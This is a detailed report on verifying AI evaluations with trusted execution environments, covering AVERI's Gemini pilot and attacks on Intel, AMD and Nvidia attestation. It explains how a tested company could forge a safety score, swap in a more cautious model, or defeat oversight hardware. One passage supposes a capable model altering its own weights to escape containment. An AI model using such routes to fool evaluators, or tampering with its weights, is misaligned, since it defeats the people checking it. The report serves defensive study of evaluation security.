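They also don't report how many hours the work took or what it cost. They say the main obstacle was still human coordination, particularly legal agreements and code review, and no longer the speed of the hardware. They put the slowdown from the TEE at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from measurements of the Gemini tests.

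In the paper's overview of the method, the evaluator receives only overall figures from the TEE. AVERI instead received the answers and judged them outside the TEE. Human judges may well be better at recognising a harmful answer, but hardware attestation cannot cover a score that people assign afterwards. If AVERI published a score from such a test, readers would have to trust that it had judged the answers fairly and reported all of them.

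All five organisations that took part have authors on the paper, so it isn't an outside review. Its first author, Andrew Trask, is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. But the paper describes the technical weaknesses quite openly, so readers can work out where the evaluators still had to trust Google.

### Google's several roles

In the 2024 rehearsal, the company that provided the model did not run the cloud. In the Gemini tests, Google did both.

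| Role | 2024 rehearsal | AVERI's test of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Provided the model | Anthropic | Google |
| Provided the questions | UK AI Safety Institute | MLCommons |
| Ran the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Made the main processor | AMD | Intel |
| Made the graphics processor | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Verified and signed the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

The argument that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer is strongest when the cloud company has no stake in the result. Google had a stake in both the questions and the score, so what AVERI could check without Google's help matters more than usual.

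#### Were these the weights that the public uses?

An outsider cannot tell whether the tested weights were the ones behind Google's public service. Trask and colleagues do not report checking this, and they publish no hash of the weights.

A hash would solve only part of the problem, because the public service would also have to prove which weights it uses, as the Attestable Audits prototype does. Google offered customers no such proof when Ansari surveyed the main AI services in May 2026.

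Researchers regard this as one of the easier problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, concludes that current methods could prove which version of a model is running. It adds that companies have their own reason to want such proof, because it would help them detect tampering by insiders. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's answers to tie them to specific weights.

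In the meantime, an evaluator could send the same harmless questions to the TEE and the public service and compare the answers. This might reveal that the two run completely different models, but small differences would be hard to interpret. Even when the model doesn't choose its words randomly, graphics processors can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A model altered to be more cautious only about dangerous requests might also answer every harmless question normally.

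Google had little reason to substitute a safer model in the pilot, because no score was published. It would have a stronger reason if a regulator or a large customer relied on the result.

#### Could anyone rebuild the software, and was it logged?

Outsiders could rebuild at most part of the software used in the evaluation. PySyft is open source, but the software that runs Gemini is proprietary. Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product, supplied the operating system inside the TEE. Its source is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because doing so requires Google's private signing keys.

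AVERI could therefore compare the attested measurement with Google's published value, but it could not derive that value from the source code. The Go team strips Apple's signatures before comparing two builds. Doing the same here might solve the problem if the signatures can be separated from the files that the hardware measures.

Trask and colleagues do not mention a transparency log. The 2024 rehearsal gave the participants a shared record of what everyone had done, but outsiders could not see it. A public log of every approval and run would have shown outsiders whether the two sides had repeated a test.

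#### Could AVERI verify the hardware?

AVERI could obtain an attestation, but Google's services verified and signed it. In the attestation standard's terms, AVERI was the relying party, and Google was the verifier and also operated the machine.

This arrangement falls short of the method Trask and colleagues recommend, in which each participant checks the chip manufacturer's signature and needs no central service. They acknowledge that the arrangement used requires more trust in Google. If AVERI checked only Google's signature, Google could in principle have used an unprotected machine and signed a report that it was protected, without Intel's help, though nothing suggests this happened.

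The software in the TEE also included Nvidia's attestation tools, which can check that a graphics processor is genuine and in confidential mode. The paper does not say whether AVERI used them itself or received the result through Google.

AVERI could reduce its dependence on Google by requesting the original evidence from the Intel and Nvidia chips and checking it against the manufacturers' certificates. To fake that evidence, Google would need a flaw in the chips, a manufacturer's help or a physical attack on the machine, which is in Google's data centre.

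Moving the test to another company's cloud would also address the physical risk, and step 2 lets the evaluator rent the machine. Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's computers and trust the TEE to protect them. Its willingness to do so would be a good indication of its confidence in the technology.

#### How much the pilot protected the questions

The pilot protects against accidents much better than a promise not to keep records does. With the ordinary interface, one wrong setting could add the questions to a training set. In the TEE, the questions would leak only if the protected software had a flaw or somebody had designed it to leak.

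The protection against a deliberate effort by Google is weaker, because Google wrote the unchecked code, built the operating system and verified the attestation. An evaluator whose main worry is contamination might reasonably accept this, as AVERI did. Before testing a model with classified questions, a government would probably want to remove at least the unchecked code and Google's role as verifier.

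### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* states that the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and describes current confidential computing as generally impractical for them. Holding two terabytes of weights would take at least 25 such processors.

Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between processors could then become a new way to leak information about the model. Researchers would have to study and fix this problem before a company could safely test its largest models this way.

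Trask and colleagues also speculate that a TEE could help contain a very capable model during a dangerous test, such as one of its hacking skills. They suggest that if the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. An ordinary launch measurement would not do this, because it does not cover later changes. The machine would also need software that kept measuring the system during the test and that the model could not tamper with.

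### The agreement between NIST and OpenMined

The US government is also interested in PySyft. On 27 March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a joint research agreement with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The two will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons.

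CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards and best practices. Its examples of what to measure include AI's effect on workers' productivity, so the agreement covers more than safety tests. The announcement names no AI company, model or deadline, and CAISI did not take part in the Gemini pilot. The agreement is therefore a research commitment and does not give the US government a way to test any particular company's model.

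*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes another, more conventional NIST programme, whose first three tasks focus on image analysis. Researchers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment on data the researchers have not seen. This protects the test data, but the work with OpenMined could matter more for companies unwilling to give an evaluator their weights.

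## TEE.fail and other physical attacks on protected memory

AVERI's test of Gemini ran on a machine in Google's data centre, where Google's staff could have opened it. Intel's and AMD's TEEs encrypt protected data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules, but in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could still extract secret keys and forge attestations with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

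### What TEE.fail achieved

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers that observes the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. It says a computer hobbyist could afford and assemble the equipment. Earlier estimates put the cost at around $170,000, a figure *TEE.fail* takes from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outsider would struggle to get both, but the server's operator already has them.

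In the most serious result, the researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had all of Intel's updates and that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for any software on any computer, with or without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a spring 2026 survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that one forged attestation passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements, and that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

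The researchers then attacked software built on these guarantees. One target was dstack, which the company Phala uses to run programs inside TEEs. They ran two programs without any protection, one a chat interface for a language model. Both still passed Intel's attestation and Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors.

On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not extract the attestation key. They got the signing keys even though AMD had added a feature to hide the virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. With such a key, an attacker can impersonate the program but not the chip. An attacker would need this kind of key for the relayed connections described in the section on Meta.

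The company in the opening example could use a stolen Intel key to sign a score of 97 refusals when its model had refused only 61 requests. It could also skip the test and sign a made-up score. The evaluator would see a genuine certificate chain, the right measurement and a fresh random number.

### Why it worked

#### Encryption that repeats itself

These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value as long as the key stays the same. An observer can't decrypt the value but can see when it recurs.

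Suppose a scoring program writes each result to the same address, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. In a simplified version of the encryption, every 1 becomes 83 and every 0 becomes 26. An observer who sees 83, 83, 26, 83 knows that the third result differed from the others. An observer who also learns any one result from another source can work out the rest. If the encryption mixed in a number that changed with every write, the same four results might become 83, 19, 64, 07, which reveals no pattern.

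Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers worked in this second way and also detected attempts to replay old data. But it protected at most 512 megabytes, whereas servers need up to a terabyte. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to reach that size, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining stronger encryption with that much memory will take more research.

#### A graphics processor that could be anywhere

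Chuang and colleagues found that they could present an Nvidia attestation from another computer's graphics processor as their own, because the attestation was not tied to a particular virtual machine.

Documentation for Intel's verification service describes the evidence from the Intel processor and the evidence from the Nvidia chip as independent. The service checks the Intel evidence itself and forwards the Nvidia evidence to Nvidia. Two valid results therefore don't prove that the two chips work together.

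The attested software in the virtual machine can make this connection by checking the graphics processor itself, as Meta's software does. But if an attacker can forge the main processor's attestation, that attestation no longer proves that the check ran.

### Three related attacks

Two research groups produced the four best-known attacks of this kind. A group from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Lübeck published BadRAM and Battering RAM. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap and, a month later, TEE.fail. In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and SGX is an Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

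| Attack | Hardware affected | Access needed | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation server processors | A memory module; in some cases, administrator rights are enough | Under $10 | Faked attestations and backdoors in protected virtual machines |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory; corruption or replay of its contents |
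| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | The server | Under $1,000 | A stolen attestation key and forged SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | The server and its operating system | Under $1,000 | Stolen Intel attestation keys; stolen program keys on AMD |

WireTap and Battering RAM exploit the same kind of encryption in different ways. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity by altering protected data. Either would be a problem in an AI evaluation, since a host might want to read the secret questions or change the score.

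The researchers behind BadRAM said they could "completely compromise the AMD SEV ecosystem", according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, however, rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. That score partly reflects how hard an attack is to carry out, so it is a poor guide to the risk from an operator, who already has the necessary access.

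### The argument over scope

Intel and AMD both say their TEEs were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to the company's earlier statement that they are out of scope and leaves that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD had responded to Battering RAM the same way a month earlier.

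The companies have a fair point, because their technical documents excluded physical attacks well before 2025. Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude them. On this view, a customer who puts a TEE in an untrusted building is misusing the product.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers do that. Some blockchain networks accept any computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is, and use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the person running the computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in his post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), where he argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

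The dispute is about what it means to protect data from the operator. Intel and AMD offer protection from the operator's software, including the hypervisor, and from administrators who work remotely. Customers may assume this protection also covers technicians who can open the machine, since they work for the same operator. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that TEEs depend on the operator's honesty about the hardware, but that standard attestation does not let customers check whether a machine is in a physically secure place.

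Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and is quoted in the Ritual employee's survey, thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the set of trusted parties altogether. Glaze sees the technology's main benefit as making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. A TEE can be worth buying for this reason even if a determined operator could defeat it.

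### What has been fixed

AMD fixed BadRAM with firmware that checks the memory when the machine starts. AMD attestations now contain a flag showing that this check has finished and found nothing wrong. An evaluator who relies on an affected processor should reject any attestation without the flag.

Battering RAM soon got past this fix, a start-up check. KU Leuven says the attack has no easy remedy because the weakness is in the hardware design. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no fix for it.

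TEE.fail has no fix either. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Machines already in data centres will therefore remain vulnerable until they are replaced, and nobody has announced a replacement that would solve the problem. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic.

An up-to-date rating from Intel is therefore no evidence that a machine has escaped attack. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but someone who stole a key to fake test results would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

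### Location checks and lists of approved chips

Because the hardware remains vulnerable, the main response has been to check where the processor is. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation can publish or sign a list of the processors in its buildings, and a relying party can reject attestations from any other processor.

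Checking attestations against a list of approved processors helps even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key. Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so a forgery made with a key from an unlisted processor still carries that processor's identifier. The forger would need a key from a listed processor, and the list's owner is supposed to keep outsiders from getting physical access to those.

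#### The schemes on offer

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's special key for cloud companies | AMD, together with a registered cloud company | Open to cloud companies, not to other organisations |
| Microsoft Azure's certificates | Microsoft | In use |
| Google's registry of host machines | Google | In use for Intel TDX by August |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or somebody acting for the owner | Draft format and first tool |
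| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations jointly | Early, with people inspecting machines in person |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Research prototype |

In spring 2026, the Ritual employee's survey found that nothing in a TDX attestation from Google's cloud showed that the machine was Google's. Anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it at home and get an attestation that looked the same. By August, Flashbots, a company that develops blockchain infrastructure, reported that customers could look up a processor's identifier in Google's registry to check whether the processor belonged to Google.

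A customer still has to combine several checks. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that Intel's certificates verify the hardware but not the virtual machine's firmware, for which Google publishes signed measurements. The registry is a separate check on who owns the machine.

Intel's scheme could bring such checks to smaller hosting companies, which offered nothing comparable in the spring. The owner signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. Three Intel engineers warn in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) that this statement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. The format also has no built-in way to withdraw an individual statement, and Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years by default. A company that sells a server should reset the processor, which gives the processor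 a new identifier and makes the old statement useless. The first version of the tool extracts processor identifiers, a step that comes before signing, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel.

TEE Anchor works in a similar way but covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors and lets an organisation revoke its own certificates. In tests, it added about five milliseconds to verifying an Intel attestation. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

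The Proof of Cloud Alliance has people inspect each machine rather than simply accepting the owner's word, and a majority of members must approve the machine's entry in a shared registry. The survey considered this too laborious for large numbers of processors and found that outsiders could not yet search the registry.

#### Who uses them

The blockchain networks the researchers had attacked were among the first to respond. According to the survey, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or added restrictions afterwards. One, Secret Network, lets machines on Microsoft's cloud join automatically because Microsoft vouches for them, while other machines need approval.

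Large cloud companies had therefore made some form of location check available by late 2026, but customers had to opt in. Ordinary attestation does not include the check, and no single scheme works across all the major chips and hosts. An evaluator who verifies only Intel's signature is not protected against a forged attestation.

### When the tested company has the machine

All these schemes assume that the organisation running the building is honest. TEE Anchor explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The assumption makes sense for a bank that rents a server from Google and worries about criminals. It makes much less sense for an evaluator testing Google's model on Google's server, because a registry entry would confirm that the company under test has physical control of the machine.

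A similar problem arises if an AI company runs an attested test in its own data centre. Location checks would also not stop the company from using attacks that need no physical access, such as the one in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which extracts AMD's root secret using only software.

The fall in the attack's cost from $170,000 to under $1,000 matters less for AI oversight than for blockchains. A hobbyist can now afford the attack, but a leading AI company could have paid the higher price just as easily. The risk of getting caught might still deter the company.

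That risk is hard to judge. KU Leuven says an attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and an evaluator cannot tell a forged attestation from a real one by its signature. But according to the survey, a physical attack in a large data centre would involve several people, any of whom could later talk. This argument is weaker when everyone involved works for the company that wants a good score, though the company would still have to consider the harm a whistleblower could do.

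*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) recommends that a neutral third party run the hardware for audits of secret software. Moving the machine to the evaluator's building would only reverse the problem, since the evaluator could then try to steal the model.

| Who houses the machine | Who has physical access | What that party might gain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | The AI company | A forged score or a look at the secret questions |
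| The evaluator | The evaluator | A copy of the model's weights |
| A neutral company | The neutral company | Little, unless one side or a government enlists it |

Imamura suggests cloud companies as natural candidates, as long as they have no reason to attack either side. A cloud company that develops its own models, or owns part of the company under test, would have trouble meeting that condition. Even a neutral host might receive a secret legal order. According to the survey, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and these can forbid the recipient from telling the customer.

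An evaluator could rent a machine from a neutral host, ask for a signed statement that the host owns the processor, and compare the processor's identifier with the one in the attestation.

Some companies will refuse to let their most valuable weights leave their premises. The evaluator would then need people on site to watch the installation, seal the machines and check the seals after the test. Apple already has an outside observer watch how its servers enter service, and the Proof of Cloud Alliance uses witnesses and tamper-evident tags, so this is practical for at least some machines. For a model spread across dozens of processors, the inspectors would have to cover every server involved throughout the test.

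## The extraction of AMD's root secret

An evaluator can use a list of approved processors to identify whose chip signed an attestation, but only if nobody has copied that chip's key. In May 2026, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Milan was the first EPYC generation to offer SEV-SNP.

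### How AMD certifies a chip

During manufacture, AMD burns a different secret into each processor's fuses, which store data permanently. The chip's secure processor uses this root secret to compute its attestation key. The key also depends on the security versions of four components: the secure processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode, which controls how the main processor carries out instructions. When AMD fixes a security flaw in one of them, it normally raises that component's version number, which gives the chip a new key.

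An evaluator checks the chip's key through a chain of three certificates. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key for one combination of versions. To get the chip's certificate, the evaluator sends AMD's server the chip's identifier and the four version numbers.

According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the server creates each certificate on request and doesn't store it. AMD can therefore certify a key for firmware it wrote years after selling the chip, without contacting the chip. To do so, AMD must compute the key itself, which implies it keeps a copy of every chip's root secret or something equivalent.

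### The hash chain

The version numbers matter because the owner of a server can reinstall old firmware with a known flaw and use the flaw to break into the secure processor. If the chip had only one key, the owner could then steal it and sign false attestations that the chip is running the latest firmware.

AMD's design gives each firmware version a different value, which the chip computes by hashing the root secret repeatedly. Versions run from 0 to 255:

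`value for version v = root secret, hashed 255 - v times`

Newer versions need fewer hashes. Code in the chip's read-only memory does the hashing before any replaceable firmware starts, and it should never pass the root secret to that firmware.

A toy example has six firmware versions, 0 to 5, so the chip hashes the root secret 5 − v times for firmware version v. The toy hash squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The root secret is 23.

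| Firmware version | Number of hashes | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 23 × 23 = 529 | 44 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 × 44 = 1,936 | 93 |
| 2 | 3 | 93 × 93 = 8,649 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 62 |
| 0 | 5 | 62 × 62 = 3,844 | 61 |

Suppose version 2 has a flaw that AMD fixed in version 3. An attacker reinstalls version 2, breaks in and finds the value 16. Hashing 16 gives 62 and then 61, the values for versions 1 and 0, but to pass as version 3 the attacker needs 93, which would mean running the hash backwards. With only 97 possible numbers, the attacker could try them all and would find two candidates, 4 and 93. The real hash, SHA-384, has too many possible results to search, a number 116 digits long. An evaluator who insists on version 3 or later is therefore safe from this attacker.

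An attacker who learns the root secret, 23, can calculate every row of the table. The versioned keys then give no protection.

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) reverse-engineered the full procedure in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. The chip runs one such chain for each component, starting each new chain from a hash of the previous result, and turns the final value into a signing key. AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older values. Asad and colleagues explain that this lets a machine with new firmware keep signing with its old key until the new certificate is available.

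### The extraction of May 2026

Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls all the software on the host, including the hypervisor, and can replace or downgrade the firmware stored on the motherboard. A server's administrator can do this remotely. AMD built SEV-SNP to withstand such an attacker, so the company cannot dismiss the result as out of scope, the way it dismissed TEE.fail and other physical attacks.

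An attacker with the root secret can forge attestations for any firmware version. A company with its own Milan server could use it to forge a safety score, as it could with a stolen Intel key. Requiring the latest firmware would not protect the evaluator, because the company could compute that version's key too, and AMD's server would supply a genuine certificate for it.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction on one Milan model, the EPYC 7413. Their paper doesn't show that it works on later generations.

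#### AMD's response

On 6 January 2026, the researchers told AMD about MilanLaunchy, which lets an attacker run code on the secure processor. AMD first planned to publish on 24 February, then asked for a delay until 12 May because the problem also affected some of its workstation processors. On 8 April, the researchers reported BadFuse, which uses MilanLaunchy's access to the secure processor to obtain the root secret.

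AMD answered the second report on 29 April. According to the paper's appendix, the company's internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

AMD takes a similar view in its public bulletin of 12 May, AMD-SB-3045. *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says it isn't possible on Milan firmware from release 1.0.0.3 onwards. The bulletin does not mention the root secret.

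AMD is right about the newer firmware, but this doesn't help an evaluator much. The read-only code cannot be updated, and Shen and Qin say it has no protection against rollback to older firmware. The 2021 fix relied on attestation to expose machines still running the old version. Someone with the root secret can sign as if such a machine were up to date, so the evaluator can no longer tell it from an updated one.

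A different key design might have prevented some of this. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed in 2021 that the key should depend on a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Malicious firmware that claimed a high version would then produce the wrong key. Shen and Qin point out that AMD could then no longer issue several releases under one version number, and that updated machines could not sign with older keys. The change would also come too late for Milan chips already in use.

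### Other breaks of AMD's protection

Researchers had broken AMD's attestation twice before. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (*Insecure Until Proven Updated*, 2019) extracted keys from first-generation EPYC processors, which offered an earlier form of SEV. Each chip had a single key for all firmware versions. AMD fixed the firmware, but the chips still accepted old releases, so an update could not solve the problem. A key stolen from one chip also worked in attacks on other machines, including fully updated ones. The researchers gave AMD the extracted keys to revoke and recommended a design that could recover from firmware flaws. AMD later introduced versioned keys with SEV-SNP.

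The 2021 attack by Buhren and Krachenfels also got around the versioned keys. It required physical access to a chip and about $42 of equipment, and it worked on all three generations of EPYC then on sale. On a Milan chip, the researchers could compute the key for every possible firmware version. An attacker could buy a processor, compute its key this way, and use the key against customers elsewhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. The 2026 extraction did the same on Milan without physical access.

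Three other recent flaws did not expose the root secret, and AMD could fix them with updates.

Google reported the first flaw, which was in how AMD's processors check microcode signatures. It let an administrator load malicious microcode and so undermine the protection of virtual machines. AMD released new microcode in 2025, along with new SEV firmware for some machines. A virtual machine can confirm from its attestation that the fix is in place.

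*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware could read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a success rate of 100%. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates it 5.9 out of 10 and lists "some Zen 5-based products" as affected. But *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a list of updates from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, includes a fix dated 15 December 2025 for Milan, which uses the older Zen 3 design. A later paper, *BREAKFAST* (2026), presents a second attack of the same type.

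Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* (2026) that a malicious host could interfere with a protected virtual machine if simultaneous multithreading was on. This common setting lets each processor core work on two tasks at once. AMD has issued updates, and its attestations show whether the setting is on, so a cautious evaluator can also require it to be off.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

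AMD lets outsiders see some of its security software, but the parts that protect and certify the root secret remain closed. Google reviewed the secure processor's firmware with AMD and found several vulnerabilities. In 2023 AMD published part of the firmware's source code, and the researcher Tom Dohrmann then found more vulnerabilities in it.

| Closed part | What a relying party has to assume |
|---|---|
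| Read-only boot code | It hashes the root secret correctly and never passes it on |
| Fuses | Nobody can read or change the root secret |
| Key generation | AMD chose unpredictable secrets, and nobody has stolen its copies |
| Certificate issue | AMD certifies only keys that belong to real chips |

AMD does not publicly document how the chip protects its root secret, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the protection before they could discover that it was inadequate. A customer who wanted to check it before buying a server would have had to do the same.

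AMD's specification describes a server that answers certificate requests, but no public log of the certificates AMD has issued. Website certificates had the same weakness before Certificate Transparency. An intruder who gained control of AMD's signing system, as one did of DigiNotar's, could certify a key that belongs to no chip. An evaluator would see a valid certificate chain, and nobody outside AMD would have a record to inspect. There is no evidence that this has happened.

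The many published attacks on AMD are not evidence that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's equivalent protection, but quickly gave up because the relevant checks were proprietary and undocumented. They could study AMD's protection because AMD had released more documentation and source code.

#### Nvidia's graphics processors

Much of Nvidia's protection for graphics processors is closed too. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct how confidential mode works on the H100, the processor used in AVERI's test of Gemini. They could read the source code of some drivers and of Nvidia's attestation tools, but not the firmware inside the processor or important parts of CUDA, the software through which programs use it. They inferred the rest by observing the drivers'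 communication with the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents and other public material.

Gu and colleagues could not establish which component produces the attestation. A 2023 conference talk and Nvidia's patents name different processors inside the chip. They think the difference doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the protected area, but it shows how little outsiders can confirm.

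Gu and colleagues also checked what the host can still read from the chip's control registers, which hold settings and status information. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the about 4.2 million positions they tried returned zero, which could mean that the chip was hiding a value or that there was nothing there. Another 1,042 still returned data, and public documentation doesn't explain all of them. The researchers asked Nvidia what these registers do and why the host needs them.

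The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the main processor and the graphics processor. On some routes, the host could see or alter information about commands, such as their position in a queue, although the commands were encrypted. The researchers could not assess the route that CUDA programs use, because the software is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

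Nvidia also burns a secret key into each chip. The chip combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key, much as Buhren and Krachenfels had recommended to AMD. But outsiders cannot examine the circuits and firmware that do this. Nvidia also issues the certificates, publishes the expected measurements and runs the service that checks whether a certificate is still valid.

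### What a relying party can do after a break

#### Refuse the whole generation

AMD uses a separate root key for most processor generations, so an evaluator can reject every Milan chip by no longer accepting the Milan root key. Rejecting them all is the most reliable response to the 2026 extraction, because an attacker cannot use a secret from a Milan chip to produce a certificate under another generation's root.

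Refusing attestations from a processor generation means that the company needs newer machines. It also fails if the newer generation has a similar flaw that nobody has published, and it doesn't help with results that the evaluator has already accepted. If a Milan server attested a safety score in 2024, the evaluator cannot tell from the signature whether the attestation was genuine, and would have to repeat the test on other hardware.

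#### Demand newer firmware

This works if an update removes the flaw and the root secret is still safe.

| Break | Does newer firmware restore trust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Key extraction, 2019 | No | The same key served every firmware version |
| Physical extraction, 2021 | No | The root secret gives the keys for new versions too |
| Microcode signatures, 2025 | Yes | The attestation shows whether the machine has the fix |
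| Fabricked, 2026 | Yes | The attestation shows the firmware version and the fix |
| StackWarp, 2026 | Yes | The updates raised the version numbers |
| Software extraction, 2026 | No | The root secret gives the keys for new versions too |

The "yes" answers no longer hold for a Milan chip once someone has stolen its root secret, because the thief can sign attestation reports as if the machine had every update.

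Checking the version number may not be enough. For Fabricked on Milan, Thomas-Krenn lists both a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version, 29, and a separate flag that shows the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists another Milan fix, from December 2025, that did not change the bootloader's version number, so an evaluator has to check for a flag in the attestation. AMD issued that fix even though it considered the flaw outside its threat model, which makes its decision to do nothing about BadFuse harder to understand.

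#### Revoke individual chips

AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates for each product, and a careful verifier checks it. But such lists normally identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, and AMD's specification gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so an entry for one chip would seem to match every chip under the same intermediate key. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a compromised chip, but a forger could keep using a saved certificate until it expires, and each certificate lasts seven years.

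An evaluator can get around this by blocking the chip's identifier. This method does not work with the keys that AMD provides for cloud companies, because their certificates omit the identifier. The chip's own key protects the delivery of those keys, so they are not an independent safeguard either.

Nvidia's system is better suited to revoking a single device because the verifier checks each certificate in the chain, including the individual graphics processor's, with Nvidia's online service. The evaluator therefore depends on Nvidia to keep that service accurate and available.

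As with Intel's keys, revocation works only if somebody discovers the theft. The evaluator should therefore not accept a Milan machine's attestation as proof of the score if the company under test controls the machine.

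## Ways to depend less on one chip vendor

AMD's protection for the root secret in its Milan processors was undocumented and inadequate. One response is to publish the design of the root of trust, so that outsiders can look for flaws before anyone relies on the chip. Another is to assume that any chip may fail and add checks that don't depend on that chip.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a small, separate security chip. Google developed it with several partners over seven years, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains it. The chip stores keys, performs cryptographic work such as signing, and checks the first software that a device loads. Customers can buy the chip from a manufacturer or have their own made, and a new owner can take control of its software updates.

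Caliptra is a block that manufacturers build into larger chips, such as server processors, graphics processors and storage drive controllers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start. It measures its own firmware, stores measurements the rest of the chip sends it, and signs attestations. Version 2 can also run secure boot for the whole chip and help it recover from damaged firmware. The complete design has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling.

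If several vendors adopt Caliptra, an evaluator could study one design and use that knowledge on all their chips, but a flaw in the design would also affect all of them. The four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. AMD and Nvidia are two of the founders, so companies whose chips an evaluator would want to check help control the design.

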